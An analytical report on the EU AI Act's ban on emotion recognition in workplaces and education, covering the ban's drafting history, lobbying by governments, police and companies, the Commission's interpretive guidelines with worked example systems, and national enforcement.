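The final definition uses the same words as the Commission's 2021 draft, because all the additions proposed in between were dropped. A 2022 compromise text from the Council of the EU added "psychological states" to make the definition "more complete and future proof". Parliament added thoughts and states of mind, extended the definition to groups, and introduced the term "biometric-based data" for data from physical, physiological or behavioural signals, whether or not the data could identify anyone.

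The definition of "biometric data" did change, however. In the Commission's draft, the data had to allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The adopted definition drops this condition, so a pulse reading can count even if nobody could recognise a person from it. According to the October note, the Council's definition was already about as broad as Parliament's new term, so Parliament gave up little when the term was removed.

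The words "biometric" and "intentions" were never in the ban, so negotiators did not remove them. The mismatch between the ban and the definition dates from Parliament's text of June 2023, which widened the definition in one amendment and wrote the ban without using the defined term in another. Parliament knew how to write a ban around a defined term, since it did so for biometric categorisation.

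Neither the drafts nor the October note explains the omission. Probably Parliament adapted the plain phrase from the joint opinion, and the later bargaining over settings and exceptions gave nobody a reason to revise the middle of the sentence. The four-setting option in the October note called for a clear definition of emotion recognition, but only to ensure that it excluded crowds, and the Council's December clause left that out.

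Leaving "biometric" out of the ban widens it if it is read literally, because it then covers software that infers an employee's mood from emails, which the definition does not. Leaving out "intentions" seems to narrow it, since software that predicts from someone's face what they plan to do meets the definition but appears to fall outside the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the ban as narrower than the definition. That is true of intentions, but for text it depends on accepting the Commission's view that the ban covers only biometric data.

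The record gives some support to that view. Parliament's recital mentioned facial expressions, movements, pulse and voice, but not written text, and the adopted recital 44 refers to biometric data. The October note also described restricting any compromise to biometric data as important, but that remark concerned the list of high-risk uses, not the ban. Someone who thinks the ban covers emails can therefore reply that the negotiators knew how to ask for such a limit and did not write it into the ban.

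## Who asked for exceptions, and what they got

Successive drafts show that negotiators took police and border guards out of the emotion ban, but they don't show which of the 27 governments wanted this. The best evidence of who did comes from Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025), in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*. Working for the journalism group Investigate Europe, they analysed more than 100 documents from meetings of the member states' ambassadors, who prepare the Council's decisions. They also interviewed people who had attended the negotiations.

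Leaked minutes are strong evidence that an ambassador made a request on a particular day. They are much weaker evidence that the request changed the law, because several governments often wanted the same thing. Position papers, where somebody has obtained them, are good evidence of what a company wanted. Counts of lobbying meetings measure access but don't show what anyone asked for.

Anonymous recollections are the least reliable. An official at the final talks told Maggiore and colleagues that negotiators reached the bans only at 6 a.m., after working all night. That fits AlgorithmWatch's *AI Act drama*, a press release from the time that complained about sleep-deprived lawmakers. But the same official recalled winning a rule that "every product would be authorised by an independent national authority", and the Act contains no such rule. Police do need prior authorisation for live facial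 recognition, according to *Automating Authority*, Jones and Lanneau's (2025) report for the civil liberties group Statewatch. In urgent cases, they can start first and apply within 24 hours.

### Requests from governments

Maggiore and colleagues report these requests, most of them from the weeks before the final trilogue in December 2023.

| Subject | Who asked for what | Outcome in the Act |
|---|---|---|
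| National security | France, 18 November 2022: keep the exclusion of security and defence. Eight other governments later agreed | Granted in Article 2(3) |
| Emotion recognition | Denmark, 29 November 2023: ban it only where there is a risk of discrimination. The Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia took a similar view, and all four were critical of extending bans to police | Police and border guards escape the ban. Employers and schools do not, whether or not there is a risk of discrimination |
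| Predictive policing | Spain, October 2023: defended it as an important tool. Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland, a month later: no complete ban | Banned only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Biometric categorisation | France, 24 November 2023: let police search for people by signs of religion or political opinion in cases of violent extremism or terrorist risk | No such exception, but an ambiguous sentence about law enforcement |
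| Live facial recognition: crimes | France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary, late November 2023: a longer list of crimes | Refused: the list has 16 |
| Live facial recognition: places | Greece, at the same meeting: exclude prisons and border zones | Granted in recital 19 |

Denmark's proposed condition on the emotion recognition ban would have required regulators to show a risk of discrimination in every workplace case, but it failed. The four governments got what they wanted on police use, though the minutes don't prove that they caused this outcome. Six weeks earlier, Spain's presidency had already offered a ban covering only work and education. Maggiore and colleagues give France part of the credit, but none of the French statements they quote mentions emotion recognition.

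Spain defended predictive policing while chairing the Council's negotiations. According to Maggiore and colleagues, only Spain and the Netherlands admit to using it. In its paper for the final trilogue, the Council asked for a very narrow ban. Henning printed the text in *The Member States’ Wish List*, the English version of the Netzpolitik article. The proposed ban would have stopped police only from opening an investigation into someone solely because of a software prediction. The adopted ban covers the prediction itself, whether or not an investigation follows.

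Police may still use such software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Jones and Lanneau explain that police can profile someone they already have reason to suspect, but can't search a large dataset for suspects. Maggiore and colleagues write that the law allows these systems as long as humans oversee them, which makes the ban sound weaker than it is. A list of names drawn up from personality profiles would still be illegal even if an officer reviewed it.

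This ban covers only criminal offences, so immigration and asylum authorities can profile people without breaking it. A campaign coalition called Protect Not Surveil tried and failed to extend the ban to these authorities. Ireland opted out of several of the Act's rules on policing, including this ban, although Irish police must still comply with EU data protection law.

The outcome on biometric categorisation is the hardest to judge. The Council turned the French request into an exception for characteristics with a direct link to a specific crime or threat. The final text dropped that exception and instead exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The quoted words may only give another example of sorting lawful datasets, or they may exempt the police from the ban altogether. Jones and Lanneau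 think the Spanish version of the Act supports the second reading, but report that the European Data Protection Supervisor warns against treating the sentence as a general exemption. Maggiore and colleagues treat the question as settled, writing that police "will be free to use the systems".

France may not have needed an exception for the example it gave, a person wearing a badge. A badge isn't a physical or behavioural characteristic, so software that detects badges may not be processing biometric data.

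For live facial recognition, the Council's December paper listed 19 crimes, three more than Spain had suggested in October. Governments that wanted a longer list may have secured those three, but the final list went back to 16. The Council also asked for 48 hours to seek authorisation in urgent cases, but the Act allows 24. Greece got more of what it wanted, as recital 19 excludes prisons and border control from publicly accessible spaces and the ban therefore does not apply there.

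Maggiore and colleagues also misdescribe the emotion ban, writing that it will stop companies "tracking customers in-store to analyse buying intentions". The ban covers only work and education, so it doesn't protect customers, and it also seems to leave out intentions. The error doesn't make the minutes less reliable, but it is a reason to check the article's summaries of the law.

Some respondents to the Commission's consultation on its guidelines made a similar mistake, according to *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025), a study by the think tank CEPS. When asked for systems that met every condition of the emotion ban, they named iBorderCtrl, the lie-detection project for borders.

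### Lobbying by the police

Police officers lobbied for exceptions too. Statewatch's *Building the infrastructure* describes the European Clearing Board, a group of national police representatives that works with Europol, the EU's police agency. The board's AI group, led by France and the Netherlands in 2023, met at least 19 times between the Commission's proposal and the Act's adoption. The Act was on the agenda at all but one meeting. In March 2023 the agenda included an instruction for members to focus on Parliament's proposed bans, including those on biometric categorisation, live facial recognition and predictive policing.

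An internal police document claims that the group's work "triggered important changes in the Council position on the AI Act". Statewatch could not verify this. Jones and Lanneau date the document to 16 February 2023, four months before Parliament voted to ban emotion recognition, so the claim can't refer to the later change that exempted police from that ban.

The document does take credit for exceptions to a duty to publish details of police AI systems, and the Act contains such exceptions. Police and migration authorities register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU's database. Police who lawfully use emotion recognition to investigate crime need not tell the people they use it on. The Czech government, which chaired the Council in late 2022, had already added a related protection for "sensitive operational data", according to Statewatch's *Council Presidency seeks more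 secrecy over police use of AI technology*.

### The national security exclusion

The French request of November 2022 concerned the exclusion in Article 2(3), which puts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes outside the whole Act. None of the bans applies to such a system, no authority supervises it under the Act, and nobody has to register it. The exclusion is much broader than an exception, which lifts one ban and leaves the rest of the Act in place, including the high-risk requirements.

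The national security exception depends on the purpose of the use, whoever carries it out. Jones and Lanneau point out that the Act doesn't cover a police force using AI for national security, or a private company doing such work for the state. But national security must be the only purpose. If a city uses the same cameras to look for terrorists and pickpockets, the Act applies at least to the search for pickpockets.

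The exclusion also affects the emotion ban. A tax office breaks the ban if it scans its clerks' faces for anxiety, but an intelligence agency that does the same to find a spy could argue that it is acting exclusively for national security.

France wanted the exclusion "maintained at all costs", which suggests it was defending wording already in the draft. According to Agence Europe, the Council's agreed position on the day of that meeting included exemptions for the military, defence and national security, as several member states wanted. Eight governments backed France at a later meeting: Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Romania and Sweden.

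The governments ended up with clearer wording than they had proposed in December 2023. Their proposal, printed by Henning, excluded systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes, but on national security it provided only that the Act would not affect member states' powers. The adopted text adds national security to the exclusion. An unnamed source in Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues that this was one of the toughest battles "and we lost it".

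Maggiore and colleagues warn that police with national security concerns could now freely use AI surveillance on political protests, but the courts may not allow it. Their article quotes the researcher Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, who points to EU Court of Justice rulings from 2020 and 2022 on telecoms companies that kept customer data. In Vogiatzoglou's reading, companies doing national security work remain subject to EU law, and a government has to justify relying on the exception. If the court applied the same approach to the AI Act, a government could not use the exception just by calling a protest a security matter.

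### What companies asked for

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, has counted lobbying meetings about AI. The first row below comes from *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), and the other two come from *Byte by byte* (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2023).

| Who met lobbyists | Meetings | With industry and trade associations | With civil society |
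|---|---|---|---|
| Members of Parliament, up to mid-January 2023 | 1,012 | 56% | 13% |
| Members of Parliament, January to mid-October 2023 | 277 | 67% | About 10% |
| Senior Commission officials, 2023 | 97 | 87% | 12% |

Industry clearly had more access, but the counts have large gaps. Only the members of Parliament who lead negotiations for their political group had to report meetings, and their assistants, who do much of the drafting, did not. The counts exclude the Council because its diplomats don't have to declare such meetings. The researchers also counted every parliamentary meeting whose description mentioned AI, so some may have had little to do with the Act. The counts don't show whether anyone discussed emotion recognition.

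Corporate Europe Observatory obtained several of the companies' own papers from the Swedish government through freedom of information requests. In September 2023 Google asked for rules on only the most capable general-purpose models, and only when used for high-risk purposes. Meta sent governments a 134-page document proposing new wording for dozens of articles. Microsoft had told the Commission in March that regulation should address "the risk of the applications and not … the technology".

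Microsoft was asking for regulation by use, which is also the basis of a setting-based ban. This approach suits a company that makes general-purpose models, because most of the duties fall on whoever applies the model to a specific task. A ban on reading emotions at work would probably cost such a company much less than having to test and document every large model.

In the final trilogue, negotiators settled the rules on general-purpose models within the first 22 hours, Agence Europe reported, and Henning writes that the bans and the exceptions for security forces led to more discussion. This is some evidence, but not proof, that governments fought over the bans while companies fought over general-purpose models.

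But the division wasn't that clear. France, Germany and Italy had opposed binding rules on general-purpose models weeks earlier. France also told the other ambassadors on 15 November 2023 that companies might move abroad if the law didn't allow wider use of AI. On the other side, Biometric Update's *AI Act exemptions, cut-outs and broad mandates top issues* reported in October 2023 that the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE opposed broad bans on biometrics and a ban on emotion recognition.

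The division may also partly reflect who was investigating. Corporate Europe Observatory looked mainly at large technology companies, and Investigate Europe looked mainly at governments. Both gave less attention to companies that sell surveillance technology to the police, although campaigners complained during the final talks that security industry lobbyists were pressuring lawmakers.

### Emotion-software companies and employers

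The companies with the most to lose from the emotion ban barely appear in the published lobbying record. iMotions, which makes research software, has published a statement, but it interprets the adopted ban rather than opposing it. According to iMotions, researchers may analyse the faces of students or employees who take part in a study, because they are not analysing them as students or employees. The company tells customers to avoid studies during lectures or exams until there is further guidance.

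The Commission's first draft contained no emotion ban, and employers' early lobbying focused on other provisions. In its position paper *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)*, the employers' federation BusinessEurope objected that the definition of AI was too broad and asked for changes to the rules on high-risk systems. DIGITALEUROPE had opposed the emotion ban, but by 2025 its *AI in the workplace recommendations* listed the ban among the existing safeguards for workers.

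The consultation on the Commission's guidelines gave companies another chance to influence the ban. Industry organisations, providers and deployers made up 47.2% of the 383 respondents, and citizens 5.7%. CEPS reports that 155 respondents wanted the Commission to clarify what counts as identifying or inferring emotions, and 143 wanted clearer medical and safety exceptions. The ban on biometric categorisation drew fewer such requests, with at most 109 on any one point.

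Many respondents argued that systems monitoring workers' health or safety should not count as emotion recognition. Some asked whether the ban covered chatbots that adapt to an employee's mood. Others feared that employers would use the exceptions to justify constant monitoring. CEPS does not match these views to named respondents, so its study can't show what emotion-software companies wanted. Those companies may have lobbied very little, or they may have lobbied in meetings that nobody had to report.

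### Whether a partial ban legitimises the rest

Campaigners objected to the exceptions throughout the negotiations. More than 150 organisations called for stronger protection of fundamental rights when the trilogue began, according to Statewatch's *Civil society calls for rights to be prioritised*. In September 2023, 116 organisations signed Amnesty International's *EU policymakers* (2023), a statement on police technology.

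On 29 November, the day Denmark spoke against a broad emotion ban, 15 organisations wrote to the Council. Their letter, ENAR's *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023), argues that partial bans on practices such as emotion recognition are "likely to legitimise rather than limit" abusive surveillance. LDH's *Lettre ouverte aux négociateurs de la loi européenne sur l'IA* (2023), sent later during the final talks, accuses governments of trying to keep AI "lie-detectors" available for policing and migration. Marda and Jakubowska had made a similar argument about the Commission's first draft, warning that putting the technology in one of the Act's lower risk categories might encourage people to adopt it.

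The argument is plausible. A police force that wants to analyse suspects' voices can now say that lawmakers considered the practice and chose to regulate it, and a seller can advertise its product as compliant. But the letters contained predictions about what the law would do, and the best evidence since then concerns facial recognition. Jones and Lanneau report that Sweden and the Czech Republic were planning laws to allow live facial recognition. Campaigners could call that legitimisation, but a country needs such a law only because the Act otherwise forbids the practice, so the ban also created an obstacle.

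Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer quoted by Maggiore and colleagues, expects the exceptions to have little practical effect. Ekker argues that an exception to a ban does not make a practice legal, because national constitutions and other laws still protect fundamental rights. This view has some support, since the Commission reportedly warned that Germany's plan to let police search the internet with facial recognition would be illegal.

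Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the legal and ethical issues of AI in Brussels, replies in the same article that oversight usually begins only after a violation. The people affected are often vulnerable and may not be able to complain or trust that anyone will listen.

Ekker's argument is weaker for emotion recognition than for facial recognition, because EU data protection law does not treat emotions as sensitive data. Police may also keep their use of emotion recognition secret, and a suspect who never learns that software analysed their voice is unlikely to challenge it under any law.

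## Deciding whether a particular system is caught

A company that wants to know whether its software breaks the emotion ban has seven questions to answer:

1. Is the software an AI system?
2. Does someone place it on the market, put it into service or use it?
3. Does it identify or infer an emotion?
4. Does it do this from biometric data?
5. Is the person a worker or a student?
6. Does this happen in the area of work or education?
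7. Is there a medical or safety reason for it?

The software breaks the ban if the answer is yes to the first six questions and no to the last. The European Commission groups the same points into four conditions in its guidelines of February 2025. It adds that each case needs its own assessment and that its examples are only indicative.

The Commission is inconsistent about how narrowly to read the ban. It wants all the bans in Article 5 read narrowly, partly because they carry the Act's highest fines. But it reads "emotion", "workplace" and "education institutions" broadly and the medical and safety exception narrowly, all of which widens the ban. It narrows the ban mainly by limiting it to biometric data and making an allowance for training. A court that applied the narrow approach throughout could answer several of the seven questions differently.

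### What people asked the Commission to clarify

In its analysis of the Commission's consultation, CEPS counted how many of the 383 respondents wanted each part of the ban clarified. Respondents could choose more than one part.

| Part of the emotion ban | Wanted it clarified | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying or inferring emotions | 155 | 40% |
| Workplaces and education institutions | 154 | 40% |
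| Medical and safety exceptions | 143 | 37% |
| Placing on the market, putting into service or use | 43 | 11% |
| Nothing | 45 | 12% |

Seventy-four respondents said they knew of a system that met every condition of the ban, 125 said they did not and 184 did not answer. Respondents named HireVue, which they described as assessing job applicants' emotions in video interviews, and Rosalyn's StableSight, which monitors exams. More respondents (94) knew of a system but could not work out whether the ban covered it.

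Nearly half of the respondents were industry organisations (20.9%), providers (15.1%) or deployers (11.2%), while civil society groups made up 14.1%. The figures therefore reflect what companies found unclear more than what worried the people whose emotions the software would infer.

### Software, supply and use

The Act defines an AI system broadly, as one that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. CEPS reports that a major concern in the consultation was that this definition could include traditional software. A recital excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, so a program that flags every call above a fixed volume is probably not an AI system. Little emotion software will qualify for this exclusion. The US privacy group EPIC explains in its *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024) that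 such systems typically compare a face or voice with examples labelled by emotion.

The second question caused the least doubt in the consultation, but a footnote in the guidelines gives reason for some. The European Commission suggests there that a product going on the market may be banned simply because its technology can infer emotions. Taken literally, this would make it illegal to sell an office tool with an emotion feature that no customer ever switched on. The Commission probably does not mean this, because it accepts elsewhere that the provider of a general-purpose system may not know where customers will use it.

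### What counts as an emotion

Article 5 mentions only inferring emotions, but recital 44 also mentions identifying them. Software identifies an emotion when it matches a face or voice to an emotion already programmed into it, and infers one when it works the emotion out, for example with a model trained on data. The European Commission interprets the ban as covering both.

Recital 18 lists 11 emotions, including anger, shame and amusement. The European Commission treats the list as open and also counts attitudes, so a seller cannot avoid the ban by reporting that an employee has an "angry attitude". The Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear whether moods count. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) have since answered this fairly clearly by treating a smartwatch "mood monitor" as emotion recognition. The draft concerns high-risk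 systems, but it applies the same definition the Commission uses for the ban.

Recital 18 leaves out plainly visible expressions unless someone uses them to identify or infer an emotion. Detecting a smile is therefore allowed, but inferring from it that the person is happy is not. The European Commission gives the example of a broadcaster counting how often its newsreaders smile at the camera. By the same logic, a supermarket could count its cashiers' smiles and pay a bonus for them. This would put much the same pressure on the cashiers as software that scored their happiness. A regulator could reply that the recital does not require the software itself to infer the emotion, so a manager who reads the smile count as a happiness score may bring the system back within the ban.

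Physical states such as pain and fatigue are also outside the definition, but stress is harder to place. *Dutch Regulators Call for Clarity on AI Emotion Recognition Ban* (Werner, 2025) reports that when the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, consulted the public on the ban, respondents found it unclear whether software that reads employees' faces for fatigue or stress was legal. The Commission relies on the recital to settle the question for fatigue. It treats stress monitoring as needing an exception, which implies that stress counts as an emotion, but it does not explain why stress differs from fatigue.

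Sellers have some room to avoid a ban on emotion recognition by choosing how to label a system's output. Aleid Wolfsen, chair of the Dutch data protection authority, warns that a high heart rate is not always a sign of fear (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP*, 2025). A manager's screen could label the same wristband reading "anxiety" or "exertion", and only the first is clearly an emotion.

### Intentions

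The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system includes intentions, but the ban leaves them out. The Future of Privacy Forum shows why this matters with the example of software that watches employees' faces in video calls and predicts who is about to resign.

The European Commission reads the ban as covering intentions too, because it wants the ban to have a similar scope to the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. The Dutch authority had already taken this view in October 2024, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. The Future of Privacy Forum doubts this reading and notes that the Commission never defines "intention". The Commission's closest example of inferring an intention is a system that infers that a student "is furious and about to become violent", but inferring fury alone would bring the system within the ban.

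It is therefore unclear whether the ban covers the resignation predictor. Its maker could argue that a court should not fine a company for something the legislature left out of the ban, and the Commission's preference for reading the bans narrowly would support that argument.

### Why an email escapes but typing does not

The European Commission's reading narrows the ban most by limiting it to biometric data. Under this reading, the ban covers software that infers emotions from faces, posture, voices or the way someone types, but not software that infers them from written text. Eye movements, heartbeats and brain waves also count as biometric data. An employer may therefore use software to infer emotions from what an employee writes in an email, but not from how hard or fast the employee types it.

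The ban itself does not contain this limit. The Commission takes it from the definition of an emotion recognition system, again for consistency with the high-risk and transparency rules. Its only example of text analysis is harmless software that defines the style or tone of an article. The same reasoning would also allow an employer to scan staff messages for resentment, which the Commission does not discuss.

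EPIC treats text as one of the usual sources for emotion recognition, alongside video, audio and signals from the body. Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, explains why the source may matter little to the person affected. In Horiuchi's example, an employer receives a score that classifies a job applicant as emotionally unstable, and makes the same decision whether the score comes from brain signals recorded by a wearable device or from the applicant's writing and old online posts. On the Commission's reading, the ban could cover the score based on brain signals (if instability counts as an emotion rather than a personality trait) but not the one based on text.

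Horiuchi would apply a common set of rules whenever someone treats a technology's result about an identifiable person as evidence of that person's mental state. The source of the data would still affect how strict the rules were, since recording brain signals can be invasive and hard to refuse. Horiuchi accepts that a limit by source is clearer. Without such a limit, the ban could also cover ordinary office software, such as a writing assistant that tells employees their draft sounds irritated.

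Developers already rely on the ban's limited scope. *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (2026) presents a method for predicting people's emotions before they express them, and notes that the ban does not categorically cover inference from text alone, which most of the paper's experiments use. The paper still recommends telling people that they are being monitored and having a human review high-stakes predictions.

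Recorded speech falls between the two categories. Software can turn a call into a transcript and then analyse only the words. The Commission does not address this directly, but recital 18 refers to characteristics of the voice, such as shouting or whispering, so the words themselves are probably outside the ban. If so, an employer can still score transcripts of staff calls, even where the ban prevents it from scoring how staff sound.

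The meaning of "biometric" is also disputed. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data is biometric only if it allows or confirms someone's unique identification. The AI Act's drafters dropped that condition, but under Recital 14 the Act's definition should be read in the light of the GDPR's. DataGuidance reports that the Dutch authority follows the recital. The Commission applies the Act's own definition, and the Future of Privacy Forum thinks the Commission has disregarded the recital.

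In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded calls. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data and did not explicitly classify it as biometric. If a court applied the GDPR's condition for biometric data to the AI Act and took the same view of voice analysis, a call centre system that scored staff for anger could escape the ban, even though the Commission uses such a system as a leading example of an illegal one.

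The European Commission has the better argument, because adding the identification condition back would undo a change the legislature made. It has also kept to its position, writing in its draft on high-risk systems that software inferring callers' emotions is emotion recognition whether or not it is meant to identify the caller.

### Whose emotions, and where

The Commission leaves customers out of Article 5's ban, even though the article refers to the emotions of "a natural person" in the areas of work and education, and a shopper is a natural person in somebody's workplace. The exclusion fits recital 44's concern with the imbalance of power at work and in education. According to CEPS, respondents to the consultation had asked for an answer on this point.

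A camera pointed at customers will often film staff too. The European Commission accepts that this is sometimes unavoidable, for instance when a system that detects aggression in a football stadium also scans the security guards. It considers such a system outside the ban because its main aim is not to assess employees. The operator must take steps to avoid screening staff and ensure the system does not harm them. The ban does not mention a system's main aim, and the Future of Privacy Forum criticises the Commission for treating the problem only superficially.

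The Commission reads "workplace" to include any physical or virtual space where people do tasks assigned by an employer or an organisation they belong to. This includes cars, building sites and video calls, and it covers contractors, trainees and volunteers. The Dutch authority also includes people working or studying from home.

Job applicants are a less obvious case, since they do not yet work for the employer. The Commission includes them because the imbalance of power may already exist when someone applies, and because the Act's other employment rules cover recruitment. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, agrees, and finds some support in recital 44, which refers to situations "related to" work and education. The Dutch authority's *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) describes a sharp rise in the use of AI in recruitment,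 including video interviews by virtual recruiters. A virtual recruiter would break the ban if it scored applicants' nervousness from their faces, but not if it scored only the words of their answers.

Education institutions include public and private bodies at every level, and the ban also covers their admissions procedures. The European Commission regards the power to issue a certificate as a key feature of these institutions, and adds training institutions, which the Act does not mention. Someone who chooses to learn Spanish at home may use an app that reads their emotions, but a school that requires its students to use the same app breaks the ban.

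Amnesty International (2025) and eight other organisations told the Dutch authority that the ban should also cover settings that Article 5(1)(f) leaves out, and EPIC asked for a ban in all contexts. No authority can extend the ban by interpretation, because the Act names the two settings where it applies.

### Medical and safety reasons

The Act allows emotion inference at work and in education for "medical or safety reasons" but does not define either term. CEPS found that only 64 respondents to the consultation could name a system that would qualify, while 128 could not. One of the examples they gave, detecting fatigue in drivers, does not need the exception because fatigue is not an emotion.

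The European Commission reads "medical" and "safety" strictly, citing the Act's aim of protecting fundamental rights. Therapeutic use means use of a medical device with a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that the product meets EU rules. General wellbeing, motivation and job satisfaction are not medical reasons. Safety means protecting life and health, so a shop cannot use the exception to look for dishonest cashiers.

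An employer with a valid reason still has to show that the system is strictly necessary, and the employer's own "needs" do not count. The Commission expects limits on how long the system runs and whom it covers, and asks whether something less intrusive would work. The employer may not use the data for anything else. A written expert opinion could serve as one safeguard. The article contains none of these conditions, although the recital limits the exception to systems used "strictly" for medical or safety reasons. A court could therefore accept the Commission's general approach without accepting every condition.

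In the Commission's best example, an employer may not measure employees' boredom or anxiety in general, but may do so where stress or a lack of concentration would create a specific danger, such as when someone operates dangerous machinery or handles dangerous chemicals. The employer may not then use the results to assess performance.

The Commission is more generous about disability, treating tools that assist autistic employees and students, or improve accessibility for blind or deaf people, as having a medical reason. This addresses one objection to the ban, but it is hard to reconcile with the strict reading, because software that tells a blind employee that a colleague looks annoyed does not treat anyone. The emotions it infers also belong to the colleague, who has no medical need.

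The Act lets member states keep or adopt stricter laws to protect workers, and the Commission suggests that a country could rule out medical uses at work altogether. This provision covers only workers, so it would not let a country do the same for students.

### The allowance for training

The European Commission also allows a call centre to run emotion recognition on its own staff if it does so only for their personal training, a use the Act does not mention. The Commission says the results must not go to those responsible for human resources or affect assessment or promotion, and the system must not have "any impact on the work relationship". Trainee actors and teachers may likewise use it in role-play if the results cannot affect their grades or certificates.

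The allowance answers the objection that the ban is hard to justify for coaching that only the trainee sees, but its legal basis is weak. The ban applies to any use that infers emotions at work, and the legislature wrote two exceptions, neither of which covers training. The Commission cites no article or recital to support the allowance. It also reads the two exceptions narrowly, which makes a third harder to justify. A national authority or court could reject the allowance, and a company that had relied on it would have nothing binding to cite.

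The conditions are also difficult to meet. Effective training makes someone better at the job, which should eventually affect their assessment. A team leader outside human resources may still decide who gets the best shifts. The Commission does not specify whether an employee can refuse the training. The safest design would show the scores only to the trainee and delete them afterwards. Even then, the system would count as high-risk, like other emotion recognition that the Act does not ban.

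### Six systems

| System | Question that decides the case | Result on the Commission's reading | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call centre scores its agents' voices | None helps the employer | Illegal | Private training, or analysing only the words |
| Same tool scores callers | 5: callers are not workers or students | Legal, but high-risk | Scoring the agents as well |
| Fatigue alarm for drivers | 3: fatigue is a physical state | Legal | Detecting anger or boredom |
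| Exam proctoring by eye tracking | 3: it detects where students look | Legal | Detecting anxiety as well |
| Burnout monitor for staff | 7: no accepted medical reason | Illegal | Possibly, use by a doctor |
| Meeting transcriber that labels mood | 4: depends on the data it uses | Illegal if it uses voices or faces | Labelling mood from the words alone |

The European Commission lists several lawful reasons for a call centre to score callers' emotions, such as measuring satisfaction or passing an angry customer to a human. Because agent and caller speak on the same line, the software has to separate their voices and ignore the agent's. But the employer could still rank agents by how angry their callers sound. The EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work would not apply, because the software would infer only customers' emotions, even though an agent could lose a promotion over the scores.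 The Act's high-risk rules on managing workers may apply instead.

An alarm that detects a driver's drowsiness doesn't infer an emotion, so it needs no exception to the emotion ban, avoids the strict conditions attached to the safety exception, and does not count as high-risk emotion recognition. If a haulage company used the fatigue data to decide which drivers to dismiss, the emotion ban would not stop it, although data protection and employment law might. The Commission's 2026 draft describes such an alarm as detecting when a driver "loses focus", whereas its 2025 guidelines treat inferring students' interest and attention as a breach of the ban. These are consistent only if the driver's loss of focus has a physical cause, such as falling asleep. An alarm that detected boredom would need the safety exception.

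The European Commission allows exam proctoring software to track students' eyes to check whether they are looking at forbidden material, because this does not infer emotions. The Commission is clear that the software breaks the ban if it also detects anxiety, although the Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether such secondary functions fall under the ban.

Many products do more than track eyes. According to EPIC, Respondus analyses students' head movements and looks for body movements that it classes as suspicious. If "suspicious" means only that a student has turned away from the screen, the software reports a movement, but if it means that the student plans to cheat, the software infers an intention. The Commission elsewhere includes inferring intentions in the ban, but it overlooks them in its eye-tracking example, where it considers only emotions.

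The European Commission says that systems that detect burnout or depression at work are illegal. This rules out screening a whole workforce for distress, even if the only result would be a private offer of counselling. But the Commission also says that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition. Depression is an illness, so the maker of a depression detector could argue that its product falls outside the ban without needing an exception. The Commission also says the ban does not apply to doctors who use emotion recognition during an examination, but it does not consider company doctors, whose patients are employees.

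The training allowance makes this result look stranger. An employer may give a call handler software that privately warns them that they sound irritated, but apparently not software that privately warns them that they are near burnout. The employer learns nothing in either case, so the imbalance of power cannot explain the difference.

**The meeting transcriber.** The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban covers a tool that mainly transcribes meetings but can also infer emotions. The Commission's examples suggest that using that feature at work is banned, since they include systems that monitor the emotional tone of hybrid teams from voices and images in video calls, even where the aim is to prevent conflict. A mood label drawn only from the transcript would probably be legal. An employer who buys such a tool therefore needs to find out how it produces the label, because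 the label itself may not show this.

A seller might try to avoid the problem by reporting only the meeting's overall mood. In 2025 the European Commission accepted that a system measuring the general noise and mood in a place does not infer the emotions of a particular person. Its 2026 draft is stricter about a similar system, and counts concert cameras as emotion recognition if they screen individual faces and voices to judge the audience's mood. On that view, a transcriber that scores each speaker's voice but displays only the average would still infer the emotions of everyone who spoke.

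## Enforcing the ban

A company can judge for itself whether its software is legal, but an authority can overrule that judgment. For the emotion ban, this is usually a national authority.

### Who can act

The EU based the emotion ban on its power to regulate the internal market and used its data protection power only for bans on certain police uses, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guidance page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Enforcement therefore follows product safety law, under which each country names "market surveillance authorities" to check goods such as toys and electrical equipment. A government may give the job to its data protection authority, but it doesn't have to.

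On 8 May 2025, Denmark became the first member state to pass a law implementing the Act, according to PPC Land's *Denmark sets precedent with early AI Act implementation legislation*. The country's Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) explains how enforcement is divided in its guide to the bans, *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. The agency enforces the bans on emotion recognition, manipulation, exploitation, social scoring and face scraping. The data protection authority enforces the bans on crime prediction and biometric categorisation, and the court administration also has a role. An employer using a camera system to infer both the mood and the religion of its staff would therefore answer to both the agency and the data protection authority.

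The minister who introduced the Danish bill told parliament in February 2025 that it would let authorities demand information, carry out inspections, issue temporary bans and publish selected decisions. The law, as published in Denmark's official legal database, Retsinformation, backs these powers with criminal fines. A company can be fined for breaching the emotion ban, giving misleading answers, keeping inspectors out, obstructing a technical examination of its system or ignoring an order.

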